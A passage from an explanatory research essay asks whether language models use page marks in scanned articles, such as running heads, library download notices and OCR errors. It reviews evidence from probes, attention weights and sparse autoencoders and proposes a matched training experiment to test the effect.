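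The model can therefore use the notice to predict much of the text, but the prose has usually shown what kind of document it is before the notice appears. By the foot of the first page, the model has already processed 650 tokens about court clerks and merchants. The notice is better evidence about the file than about the argument, since it suggests that the text is a scan from a digital library and that more notices, broken words and misread letters will follow.

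Running heads should be most useful when a sequence begins in the middle of an article, because the head may be the first place the title and journal appear. The head may also contain words that the model can copy into its next predictions. Fan and colleagues suspect that such copying is why training loss fell faster with full web addresses, whose last part often summarizes the page. Lower loss after a running head would therefore not by itself show that the model had learned anything about the journal.

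Different text also follows a running head and a chapter heading. A new sentence usually follows "CHAPTER IV.", but after "THE HARBOUR COURT 213" the model should predict "portant", the rest of the interrupted word. Researchers could test whether any base model makes this distinction by comparing the probabilities of "portant" and a capitalized word after the running head. If the capitalized word were much more likely, that would suggest the model had treated the running head as a chapter heading.

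### What an internal feature would show

Some researchers look for this kind of information inside the model, for example by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about a text from the model's internal activations. In *Beyond URLs*, probes on the later layers identified without error which of 13 journalists had written a *Guardian* article. Probes on a middle layer did better on models trained with web addresses than on the model trained without labels. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the author, but not that the model uses it to predict the next word.

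Attention weights, which measure how much a model draws on each earlier token, can also be misleading. Fan and colleagues found that much of the attention to a web address went to the opening "https://", which carries no information about the document. Training with only that part as a label gave 46.6 percent, no better than training without a label. Heavy attention to a download notice would therefore be weak evidence that the notice affects the prose.

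Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into thousands of features. Ideally each feature responds to one recognizable thing. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from one of Google's models and kept 16,261, after discarding those that were too rare, too common or of poor quality. Some features responded to several unrelated things, and others had no clear interpretation.

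Even a clear description of a feature may not reveal what the feature does. The researchers chose features whose descriptions matched a desired behaviour, but the selection had a similarity of only 0.03 to the pattern they had measured from examples, where 1 is a perfect match. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41.

No published study seems to report a feature for download notices, running heads or OCR errors. A feature that was active on "This content downloaded from" would show that the model distinguishes those words from other text, but it might also respond to the word "downloaded", to legal notices in general or to any text that has appeared before.

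To show that a model has a concept of a page, researchers would need to find a single internal signal that responds to running heads, page numbers and notices from different libraries, and that grows stronger toward the foot of the page. Altering that signal should change when the model predicts a notice and whether it resumes the interrupted sentence. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku found similar evidence for a concept of line width.

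### The missing experiment

To test scholarly stamps directly, researchers would train matched models on four versions of the same articles:

| Page marks in the training text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | baseline |
| The article's own running heads and notices | effect of real page marks |
| Marks from other journals and libraries | same form, wrong source |
| The journal's name once, at the start | comparison with web-address labels |

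Researchers would test each model on new articles with the correct marks, the wrong marks or none. As in *MAPLE*, this comparison would separate what a model learned in training from what it can use in a prompt. The main measure should be the loss on the prose after each mark, excluding the mark itself. If the correct marks help no more than the wrong ones, the model is not using the information in them.

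Mukherjee and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models in about five days on four A100 processors. At that rate, three runs of each version would take 60 days on the same machine. Repeated runs matter because web addresses changed average scores by only about one point, and page marks would probably have a smaller effect.

The results for web addresses suggest that a wrong running head would make the following prose slightly harder to predict, mainly in sequences that begin mid-article. A notice from the wrong library should make hardly any difference.

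Researchers could use less compute by testing an existing base model instead of training one. They could give it the second half of an article with the correct running head, a running head from another journal, or no running head, and compare the loss on the prose. This would show whether the model uses running heads, but not whether it learned to do so from scanned articles, since it could be applying what it learned from titles and headings in other text.
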